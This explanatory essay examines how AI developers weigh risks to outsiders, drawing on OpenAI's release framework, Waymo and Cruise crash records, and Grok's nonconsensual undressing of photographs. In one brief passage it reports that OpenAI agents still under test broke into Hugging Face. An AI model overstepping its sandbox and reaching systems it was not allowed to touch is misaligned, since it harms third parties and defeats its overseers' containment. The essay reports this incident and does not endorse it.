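# How AI developers weigh risks to people who have no say in a release

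## Who bears the risk of an AI release, and who decides

When an AI developer releases a system, investors stand to earn money and customers get a tool, but part of the possible harm falls on people who neither built the system nor bought it, such as a pedestrian hit by a driverless car or a firm whose network an attacker enters with a model's help. Economists have long studied decisions of this kind, with factory smoke as the standard example. AI makes these decisions harder because nobody knows well how likely much of the harm is, and because a competitor is often about to release something similar.

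OpenAI reported in a post of 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra*, that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest danger level in the company's own rules. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was preparing to release it under stronger safeguards.

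OpenAI gains revenue from such a release, and its customers gain a capable assistant. A hospital that has never dealt with OpenAI is better off if the vendor of its records software uses Astra to find and repair a security hole, but worse off if an attacker gets round the safeguards and finds the hole first. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, states that the company "may" seek input from outside experts "and other stakeholders". It does not mention consulting the general public. In November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company also began to let four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine its models and safeguards from the inside. These organisations specialise in how AI systems behave and do not represent the hospital.

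The hospital is a third party, or outsider, meaning that an AI system may harm it although it is not the system's developer, investor, customer or user. What happens to it is an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) add that when an externality is harmful, nobody compensates the third party and market prices do not reflect the cost. They trace the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote in 1920 about industrial smoke and about a beneficial externality, the spread of knowledge. In one of their more ordinary AI examples, the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres.

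If a court makes a developer pay for all the damage it causes, the cost is no longer external, and the developer has a selfish reason to avoid it. Harm to users is only partly external, because they chose the product and the developer loses revenue if they leave. Outsiders can't put that financial pressure on the developer because they aren't customers.

The size of the harm also depends on what one compares it with. Absolute risk is the total probability and severity of harm from a system, whatever others do. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to a chosen baseline, such as existing tools or rivals' models. Suppose attackers would do $400 million of expected damage with a new model and $350 million with the tools they already have. The absolute risk is $400 million and the marginal risk is $50 million.

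Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline it is measured against. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, uses a fixed baseline in one biological threshold, which compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021. If the baseline is instead whatever rivals now offer, it rises each time a rival releases something, so the marginal risk of each new model can stay small while the absolute risk keeps growing.

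### Stages of release

A release decision is any choice to let more people use a system, and one model usually passes through several. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. In research, staff train and test a model inside sandboxes, computing environments that restrict what it can reach. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Outsiders can be at risk even in the research stage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were still being tested broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and the company later tightened its containment.

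External deployment covers a wide range. Three years earlier, Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, had set out six levels of access, based on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022:

- fully closed, where only the developer can use or study the system;
- gradual or staged release, as with GPT-2, which OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months in 2019;
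- hosted access, where users type into a page that the developer runs;
- access through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model;
- downloadable access to the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model;
- fully open, with the training data and other components published as well.

For an outsider, the step to downloadable weights is probably the most important one on this list. While the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse, limit the number of requests and cut off accounts. Once people have the weights, they can weaken or remove content filters, and the developer has no good way to track them. Weights can also get out when the developer plans a more cautious release. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI began in 2022 by offering its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted model, and the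 weights leaked 12 days later.

### How a large developer approves a release

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's staff first run automated tests to see whether a model may have reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. They send a report of the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. If the group concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, it assesses the safeguards using a second report, which covers the ways severe harm could occur, what guards against it and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions.

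The group advises executives, who make the final decision and can reject its advice. A board committee oversees the executives, and OpenAI (2025) stated in an update on its voluntary commitments that this committee can delay a release over unresolved safety concerns. Some details may be out of date, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework. In November 2026, OpenAI still included both the advisory group and the board committee in its description, but with the softer wording that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

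Estimating harm to outsiders is a large part of the advisory group's job. But the people who advise and decide belong to the company or to the board above it, and outside expert opinion is optional. Solaiman observed more generally that the people most affected by AI systems rarely work at large technology companies.

OpenAI applies the procedure only to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Other parts of its safety work deal with smaller harms.

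### The most vulnerable and the most responsible

How far this separation holds across the industry is partly a matter of judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a large Delphi study of expert judgements on it. A Delphi study is a survey in repeated anonymous rounds. In each round after the first, participants saw the others' ratings and reasons and could revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk and seven types of actor. Experts rated how vulnerable an actor is to a risk and how responsible it is for dealing with it, both on five-point scales.

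Users and "affected stakeholders" received the highest vulnerability ratings, with medians of 4 to 5 on nearly every risk. Affected stakeholders are close to third parties as defined above: members of the public, consumers, and employees subject to AI decisions, whether or not they use the system themselves. They scored only 2 to 3 on responsibility for most risks, while developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies scored 4 to 5.

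The gap between developers and the public is clearer on responsibility than on vulnerability. Developers typically had vulnerability ratings of 3 to 4, not far below the public's. But Saeri and colleagues explain developers' ratings by the liability, reputational damage and regulatory action that can follow a failure, whereas users and the public suffer direct harm.

Saeri and colleagues describe the result as a form of moral hazard, in which whoever could take precautions does not bear the full consequences of failing to take them. People exposed to a risk often cannot control it themselves, as with airline passengers, who cannot inspect the engines. In aviation, medicine and nuclear power, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give the responsible parties a reason to act, but Saeri and colleagues judge that comparable mechanisms for AI are "nascent or absent".

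This study deserves a fair amount of weight as evidence about who is exposed, because the experts reached consensus on 81% of the pairs of actor and risk with a median of "extremely vulnerable", against 14% of those at "moderately vulnerable". Many of the experts work on AI risk and some nominated themselves, so they may be more worried than AI experts at large, and 79% came from Europe or North America. The responsibility score also combines who can act, who ought to act and who causes the harm. More importantly, the panel rated broad kinds of risk, not any actual release. An incentive to neglect outsiders is a reason to look for neglect, but it does not show that a particular company neglected them.

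### What a release implies about the weight on others' harm

A simple decision rule makes it easier to see what would show that. Suppose a developer releases a system if

G − C + w(B − H) > 0

G is the developer's own gain, and C is its own cost, including safeguards and any compensation it expects to pay. B is the expected benefit to others, and H is the expected harm to them that nobody compensates. The weight w is how much the developer counts harm to others relative to the same harm to itself. At w = 1 the two count equally, below 1 harm to others counts for less, and at 0 the developer ignores everyone else.

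Suppose G is $100 million and C is $20 million, so the developer nets $80 million. The table shows which weights are consistent with a decision to release, given different beliefs about how the release affects everyone else.

| What the developer believes | Value of the rule, in $ millions | Weights that fit a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm of $400m, no benefit to others | 80 − 400w | below 0.2 |
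| Harm of $400m, benefit of $500m | 80 + 100w | any from 0 to 1 |
| Harm of $50m, no benefit to others | 80 − 50w | any from 0 to 1 |
| Harm of $400m, of which others would cause $350m anyway; no benefit | 80 − 50w | any from 0 to 1 |

In the first row, the developer counts a dollar of other people's losses at less than 20 cents. In the third, a developer that gives others equal weight still comes out $30 million ahead. The release looks the same from outside in all four rows, whether the developer gives little weight to harm to others, expects little harm, expects a large public benefit, or believes somebody else would release anyway.

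More generally, a release reveals a discount only if the developer believed at the time that the net harm to others, H − B, exceeded its own net gain, G − C. The outcome does not settle what the developer believed, because a disaster can follow an honest mistake, and a release that the developer expected to do harm can turn out well by luck.

Holding a system back is also evidence of concern for others, though weaker than it may look. With the beliefs in the first row, a refusal to release shows only that w is at least 0.2, so the developer may still steeply discount effects on others. Self-interest can also lead a developer to act as if it cared about others. A developer with w = 0 that faces a tax equal to H − B will make the same choices as one with w = 1 and no tax. Pigou's theory recommends this tax, but Faivre and Cen note that the cost to others is often hard to estimate. The threat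 of lawsuits works in a similar way, so good conduct under strict liability is weak evidence about w.

In practice, the four explanations in the table overlap. A developer that cares little about outsiders has little reason to pay for a careful study of how a system might hurt them, and a cheap study may well find less risk. If so, the developer's low estimate of the risk is sincere, but it also results from how little weight the developer gives to outsiders.

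The belief that others would release anyway causes a different problem when several developers hold it at once. Suppose either of two developers, releasing alone, would cause $350 million of harm, and both together would cause $400 million. Each expects the other to release, so it counts only the $50 million that its own release would add, and both go ahead. Their estimates add up to $100 million, which leaves $300 million of the harm uncounted. This can happen even if each developer is right about the other and gives outsiders equal weight. Saeri and colleagues' expert panel placed competition among developers in the top five risks for expected severity and said that race pressure makes the worst risks more likely.

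A developer can also apply this reasoning to harms but not to benefits. If a rival's model would cause most of the harm anyway, it would presumably bring much of the benefit too. Subtracting the rival's share from H but not from B makes almost any release look good.

The rule is crude in several ways. H is an average over possible outcomes, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $400 billion catastrophe and a thousand certain frauds of $400,000 each both give H = $400 million. Only the catastrophe would count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. Someone also has to put a dollar value on injuries and deaths. And the rule treats the company as a single decision-maker, although advisers may estimate the harm and executives may decide how much weight to give it.

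Using a single w for both benefits and harms is another simplification, and it can change the answer. Suppose the net gain is again $80 million, B is $300 million and H is $400 million. A release then implies that w is below 0.8, a noticeable discount. If the developer instead counts benefits to others in full and discounts only the harms, any weight on harm below 0.95 is enough for a release. A developer could easily discount harms more than benefits without noticing, since people who benefit from a product tend to become customers and write in to say so, while many of those it harms may never learn that the product was involved.

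## Driverless cars: harm to other road users, counted per mile

Someone hit by a driverless car generally knows what hit them, and since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road-safety regulator, has required operators to report such crashes. Harm to outsiders is therefore probably better measured for driverless cars than for any other AI product. These outsiders are pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, who have not agreed to share the street with the software.

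### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service. Its regularly updated web page of crash data, *Safety Impact*, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives Waymo's count of injury crashes by type, whoever was at fault.

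| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Two vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Two vehicles, side to side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |

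Waymo's cars have front-to-rear injury crashes at a rate nearly 50% lower per mile than human drivers. These crashes still make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, against roughly a sixth for human drivers, because the rates of other types fell much more. The larger share could be mistaken for a new danger to people driving behind or in front. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of driverless and human crash types, also distinguishes a crash type's share of the total from its rate.

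Both groups are safer than they were, but people outside the car seem to gain less than people inside it. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself fell by 95%, from 1.06 per million miles to 0.05. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle fell by 82%, from 1.61 to 0.29. The difference between these rates is the rate of crashes in which only somebody else's airbag went off, which fell by about 56%, from 0.55 to 0.24. This pattern could result from a company caring more about its passengers than about other drivers. It could also result from the mechanics of rear-end crashes, in which the front airbags at risk of going off are those of the car behind.

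### How far to trust the comparison

Waymo's human benchmark comes from police crash records and state mileage data for the counties where it operates. It covers passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates are higher in dense areas. It also adjusts the benchmark for injury crashes to account for the 32% that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police.

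Most of Waymo's advantage remains without that correction. The human rate drops from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage shrinks from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are counted. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, as well as old cars without modern safety features. Waymo acknowledges that a comparison with sober drivers would be useful but says that the mileage data for it are hard to get. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found that bodily-injury claims were 92% below those of the overall driving population and 90% below those of drivers in recent models. These are third-party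 claims, so they come close to measuring harm to other road users. However, the reinsurer Swiss Re did the study in collaboration with Waymo.

Independent evidence is more limited. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared crash rates in San Francisco using data that the companies had reported to regulators. Waymo's rate was below the human benchmark, while its competitor Cruise's was well above it. They had only about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, and a count of all crashes includes many minor ones. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars travel only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance, and safety advocates told Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, that the data are incomplete. However, Waymo publishes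 its crash list and mileage, so others can redo the calculation. The objections mostly concern how far the result applies to other roads and other comparisons, and a reduction of this size would remain even if the benchmark were off by a fair amount.

The data can't yet show whether Waymo's cars are involved in more or fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and it does not report deaths separately. Even average driving would produce few deaths over that distance. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) puts US road deaths in 2016 at more than 37,000, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so 271 million miles of average driving would involve roughly three deaths. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or worse, against 58 expected, and anywhere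 from none to all three could have been fatal. The national average also includes freeways and rural roads, which differ from city streets.

### Dangers that have not yet become crashes

A car that drives past a stopped school bus does not add to an injury count unless it hits a child. NHTSA documented Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin passing school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo issued a software recall, reporting no collisions in its filing, and every car had the fix by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator began to examine whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after every car had it. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* mentions that the National Transportation Safety Board is also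 investigating the school-bus problem, and that NHTSA is investigating a crash in January in which a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

Waymo also recalled 3,791 cars in spring 2026 because they could slow down for a flooded road and still drive into it. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), the company restricted its cars on 20 April, the same day as the first incident. A few weeks later it recalled almost 3,900 cars because cars had failed to recognise closed freeway ramps. *Alphabet-Tochter Waymo ruft fast 3.900 Robotaxis zurück*, from trend, reports more than a dozen incidents since early April in which cars drove into active construction zones. Road workers are among the people who have no say in a release, and Waymo's published comparison would miss harm to them on freeways because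 it leaves freeways out.

Waymo's responses to flooding and to school buses are weak evidence that it gives less weight to people outside its cars. A flooded road mainly endangers whoever is in the car, and Waymo acted within a day. Mishandling a stopped school bus mainly endangers children outside the car, and a year after the fix NHTSA was still asking whether it had worked. The evidence is weak because keeping cars away from flood-prone roads in bad weather is probably much easier than getting them to respond correctly to every bus. Better evidence would be what Waymo's staff thought each fix would cost and achieve. One driverless-car company's internal discussions are partly public.

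### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and fled. The collision threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and that car hit her too. It stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. Cruise later explained that the software had wrongly classified the car's collision with her as a side impact and that the car was trying to pull over.

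Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what the company had told regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. The resulting report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, shows almost hour by hour what the company knew.

At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, an engineering director posted in an internal channel that the car had apparently moved with the pedestrian underneath. Staff discussed this at a 6 a.m. crisis meeting attended by more than 100 people. Senior leaders discussed it at 6:45 and decided to leave the company's public statement as it was. Communications staff continued to tell reporters into that afternoon that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

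In a meeting to prepare for Cruise's 10:30 a.m. call with NHTSA, the deputy general counsel regarded the dragging as the "Biggest issue candidly", according to an employee's notes. Cruise planned to play NHTSA a 45-second video of the whole crash and wait for questions. The connection kept failing, the regulators never saw the full video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent them the video at 1:40 p.m. An hour later it filed its first written report, which omitted the dragging even though NHTSA asks for "post-crash details". The second report, a week later, also omitted it. Cruise included it in the third, after GM urged a more thorough review.

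Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. The firm did not interview the regulators or assess whether the cars were safe. Smith (2024), a law professor who studies driverless cars, points out that both Cruise and GM were the firm's clients, and that the report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. The finding about intent therefore deserves less confidence than the timeline, which is based largely on messages that staff wrote at the time.

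California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reported that by January 2024 Cruise had stopped its driverless service everywhere and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had resigned.

### The decision to keep driving

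Cruise's decision to keep its cars on the road after the crash shows most clearly how it weighed the risk to outsiders. At 12:40 p.m. on 3 October, its safety and engineering teams told senior leaders that the car had dragged the woman, and asked whether to ground the fleet until engineers could improve how the cars detect a person underneath or very close by. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify a shutdown, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event. The cars continued to drive in California for three more weeks.

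So the decision-makers knew that a specific fault had just badly injured an outsider and could do so again. Their stated reason was a low estimate of how often that would happen. The available data were too limited to show whether the estimate was reasonable. Cruise called this its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving, a rate of about 0.2 per million miles. That is lower than the roughly 0.34 pedestrian-injury crashes per million miles that Waymo's later benchmark implies for human drivers in its cities. But with only one event, the true rate could, by standard statistics, be anywhere from close to zero to about 1.1 per million miles, three times the human rate. The count was also uncertain. NHTSA had only just begun to look into other incidents involving pedestrians, and 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians* quotes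 the agency as calling the total "unknown".

The data were therefore too thin to show whether the cars were dangerous or safe. Vogt and West treated that as a reason to continue. They may have believed that the cars prevented more injuries than they caused. But a mistaken shutdown would have mostly harmed Cruise, which was trying to expand, while mistakenly driving on would have mostly harmed pedestrians. The report has no record of the executives weighing these harms against each other, so w remains unknown.

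Cruise's handling of the press is stronger evidence, and it shows that protecting the company's reputation mattered a great deal to its executives and communications staff. Executives wrote that night that the company was "under siege", and communications staff kept quiet about the dragging to avoid another round of news coverage. This does not show how they valued another person's injury, but withholding the facts delayed others who might have acted on the danger.

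### What Cruise knew about children

In November 2023 The Intercept reported on internal Cruise safety documents from before the crash. Several outlets quoted from them:

- In one document, according to InsideEVs' *Cruise's Troubles Continue*, Cruise staff wrote that its cars "may not exercise additional care around children" and might need to be able to tell them from adults.
- After running simulations, staff could not rule out that a fully autonomous car might have struck a child, according to Futurism.
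- In a test drive that The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children* describes, a car recognised a child-sized dummy and still hit it at 28 miles per hour.

The first document shows that somebody at Cruise had identified a group of outsiders who might face extra danger, but it doesn't indicate how much. The simulation shows that staff took the possibility of a collision seriously. The dummy test is harder to interpret without knowing which version of the software was running, since companies run such tests partly to find failures before the public encounters them.

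Futurism also relays a more serious claim, that by Cruise's own assessment its cars did not meet the standard of driving as safely around children as an average Uber driver. Smith told The Intercept that management's apparent response was to keep going. If executives read that assessment and believed it, they knew that replacing a human driver with a Cruise car raised the risk to children. This is the closest the public evidence comes to a known harm to outsiders. It still doesn't prove that executives discounted harm to outsiders, because they may have believed that the cars made adults much safer.

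Cruise disputed the conclusion. Gizmodo Australia's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled to Detect Children* (2023) quotes a reply in which the company said its cars beat the human benchmark in tests of critical collision-avoidance scenarios involving children. Both the reply and the memos could be accurate, since a car may brake faster than a person in an emergency and still approach a playground too fast. The Intercept also reported that Cruise had begun to run fewer driverless cars in the daytime, when children are about. That suggests some concern for children, or at least about the lawsuits and headlines if a car hit one. No Cruise car is known to have hit a child.

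### The cost of waiting

The main argument for putting driverless cars on the road before they are nearly perfect is that human drivers kill people in the meantime. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, built a model to estimate how many lives an earlier release would save. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They improve as they accumulate miles, and by 2035 they are about 90% safer. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million American lives. In the other scenario, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect, in 2040. People then adopt them faster, but by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives, 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

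These two scenarios come from a set of 500. An early start saved more lives in the long run in all of them, and in the short run in most. The result depends on a few assumptions, most importantly that cars need wide use to improve quickly. Waymo's experience casts some doubt on that assumption, because the company reached its large reductions with a few thousand cars on selected streets, without selling a barely better car to everyone. RAND notes that there is no agreed way to tell when a car has become safer than a human driver. Kalra thinks the right time for release is probably when the cars are somewhere between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect, partly because a bad crash could turn the public against the technology. Her husband was president of a driverless-vehicle start-up at the time, though RAND says he had no influence on the work.

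Even if the model is right, it is of little use in judging a decision like Cruise's, because a pause to repair a known fault leads to far fewer deaths than a delay of 20 years. Suppose Cruise's cars had been as safe as Waymo's are now, and the pause had kept them from driving a million miles. Human drivers have about 0.2 more serious-injury crashes than Waymo's cars over that distance, so the pause would have led to about a fifth of one additional crash.

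A more basic reply is that a lower average rate of harm does not settle who may impose the remaining risk, or on whom. Passengers accept a risk in exchange for a ride, but cyclists get nothing in exchange, and a company's executives, unlike a human driver, are not in the car. Defenders can fairly answer that pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, and that nobody could drive if every pedestrian had a veto. In practice, public authorities consent on everyone's behalf by granting permits. Pedestrians therefore have their say through the regulator, so it is a serious problem when a company leaves the regulator without the facts.

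Total harm can hide who bears the risk, so harm to each group needs to be counted separately. For example, a hypothetical driverless fleet could be compared with human drivers over 100 million miles.

| People injured | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In vehicles | 300 | 110 |
| Pedestrians | 30 | 15 |
| Cyclists | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 350 | 160 |

The fleet cuts total injuries by 54%, so RAND's argument would support putting it on the road. But it shifts some of the remaining risk onto cyclists, whose injuries rise by 75%. Someone who drives most days and cycles occasionally is much safer, while a bicycle courier faces more risk with no benefit in return.

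Suppose the company believes it could bring cyclist injuries back down to 20 by slowing its cars on streets with bicycle lanes, at a cost of $3 million in longer trips, or $200,000 for each injury prevented. If it refuses, but routinely spends up to $500,000 to prevent an equally severe injury to a passenger, it is counting a cyclist's injury at less than 40% of a passenger's, and the overall safety record would not show this.

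Waymo's published figures show that injury crashes fell for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, so they show no shift of harm from one of these groups to another. The figures do not separate children from adults, the division that worried Cruise's safety staff.

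## Grok's image editing: harm to people who never used the product

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that people can use in its own app or inside X, the social network Musk also owns. In late December 2025, X added a button that let any user alter any publicly posted picture with Grok, and people soon used it to undress women and children in photographs. The people in the photographs had not asked Grok for anything, and many of them may never have learned about the altered images.

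Some of the people harmed had a relationship with the company. A woman who posts a picture of herself on X uses the network, though not the image editor. She can put some pressure on X by leaving, but a child in somebody else's family photo can't.

### The launch and the first three weeks

X's mobile app had let users edit other people's pictures since at least April 2025, through a menu that appeared when they held a finger on an image, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025). The December change made the feature much easier to find. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported on Christmas Day that people could not opt out of having their pictures edited, and that X did not notify them when it happened.

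- **24–25 December:** Users complain that anyone can alter photos of real people without consent. One of those quoted in PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) says she will stop posting images on X.
- **Start of January:** X's Safety account warns that people who prompt Grok to make illegal content will face consequences, a statement that Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) repeats.
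- **By 3 January:** Grok's account admits to "lapses in safeguards" and promises urgent fixes, as Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reports. The chatbot writes posts for this account, so it is unclear whether anyone at xAI approved the admission.
- **5 January:** Ofcom, the British communications regulator, gives X until 9 January to explain itself. By then, according to UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images*, the company has dismissed a Reuters inquiry as media lies and Musk has answered public figures' concerns with laughing emojis.
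- **9 January:** xAI restricts image generation on X to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the separate Grok app still lets people make pictures for free.
- **12 January:** Ofcom opens a formal investigation.
- **14 January:** X stops all users, paying or not, from using Grok's account on the network to put real people into revealing clothing. The separate app reportedly continues to undress people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

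According to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, Musk joined in at first by reposting generated pictures of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis.

### How many images Grok made

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, produced the most widely quoted estimate. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made on X between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, with help from AI software. This implies a total of 3,002,712 sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH also estimated that 23,338 of the images showed minors, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*.

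The sample was so large that sampling error could shift the 3 million figure by only about 30,000 either way. The figure for minors is less certain because it works out to about 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Classification errors probably matter more, because it is often hard to judge from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19.

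CCDH's definition of "sexualised" is also broad. It covers underwear and swimwear as well as sexual positions and bodily fluids, so the 3 million pictures include both ordinary bikini pictures and much more degrading ones. CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or try to determine consent. Some of the pictures may show people who edited photos of themselves, or people who don't exist.

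In a separate estimate that it called conservative, The New York Times (2026) found that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million over nine days, most likely contained sexualised images of women. This estimate is lower partly because it leaves out men and children.

Two smaller studies add to CCDH's findings. The Guardian reported that a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin analysed about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. The sample is too small to apply that share to CCDH's total, but it suggests that lack of consent was common. The research group AI Forensics examined images from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% showed people in "minimal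 attire", and that 2% of those people appeared to be 18 or younger. CCDH's figures imply that minors appeared in about 0.8% of sexualised images. The percentages may differ because the studies covered different periods, or because AI Forensics included 18-year-olds and used Google's Gemini model to judge age.

Some later accounts overstate the findings. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH's 23,000 is a central estimate of sexualised images, some of which may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. None of these studies counted how many different people the images show.

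People could have made many such pictures without Grok. Apps for undressing women in photographs have existed since around 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, and Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok. The marginal risk of the new button was therefore smaller than the absolute risk, but probably still large. The New York Times found that Grok's output in a few days exceeded the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites. That comparison is rough, since those sites hold only what people chose to upload, and much of it is probably more explicit. But Grok was free, required no extra app and posted the result as a reply to the original picture, so many people who used it would probably never have looked for an undressing app.

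### What xAI had reason to expect

xAI had seen this misuse before December 2025. In May, an investigative report showed Grok answering requests such as "remove her clothes" by publicly posting the edited picture, according to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos*. When xAI launched its image generator Grok Imagine in August, experts warned of the later scandal, according to Delante's *New Controversies with xAI’s Grok* (2026). Delante is a marketing agency and reports this second-hand, but the May incident alone showed that people would make such requests.

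xAI's acceptable use policy also already forbade users to depict real people in a pornographic way or to sexualise children. The company had therefore recognised the harm, though in a rule for its customers that did not commit it to hold back a feature. Its risk management framework of August 2025, which deals with what xAI itself should do about dangerous models, concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Undressed photographs of private individuals are well outside that range, much as they are outside OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

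The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) separately requires very large online platforms, including X, to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X did not mention Grok as a possible risk in any of its three annual risk reports. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely enough related to it. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has not yet ruled on that question.

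The reports' sections on protecting minors mostly cover age checks and minors' access to the platform. X was thus thinking of children mainly as users. Age checks do nothing for a child who never uses the site but whose aunt posts a holiday photo of them there.

These reports don't rule out that X sincerely expected little harm, but if it did, it formed that estimate without assessing Grok. Vergnolle also cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Other staff may have worked on safety under different titles, but a team that small could hardly have studied how a new feature might affect people who didn't use the product.

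The scale may still have surprised xAI. Users had been able to edit other people's pictures in the mobile app for eight months, apparently without anything on this scale. The company could in good faith have underestimated how much difference a more visible button would make.

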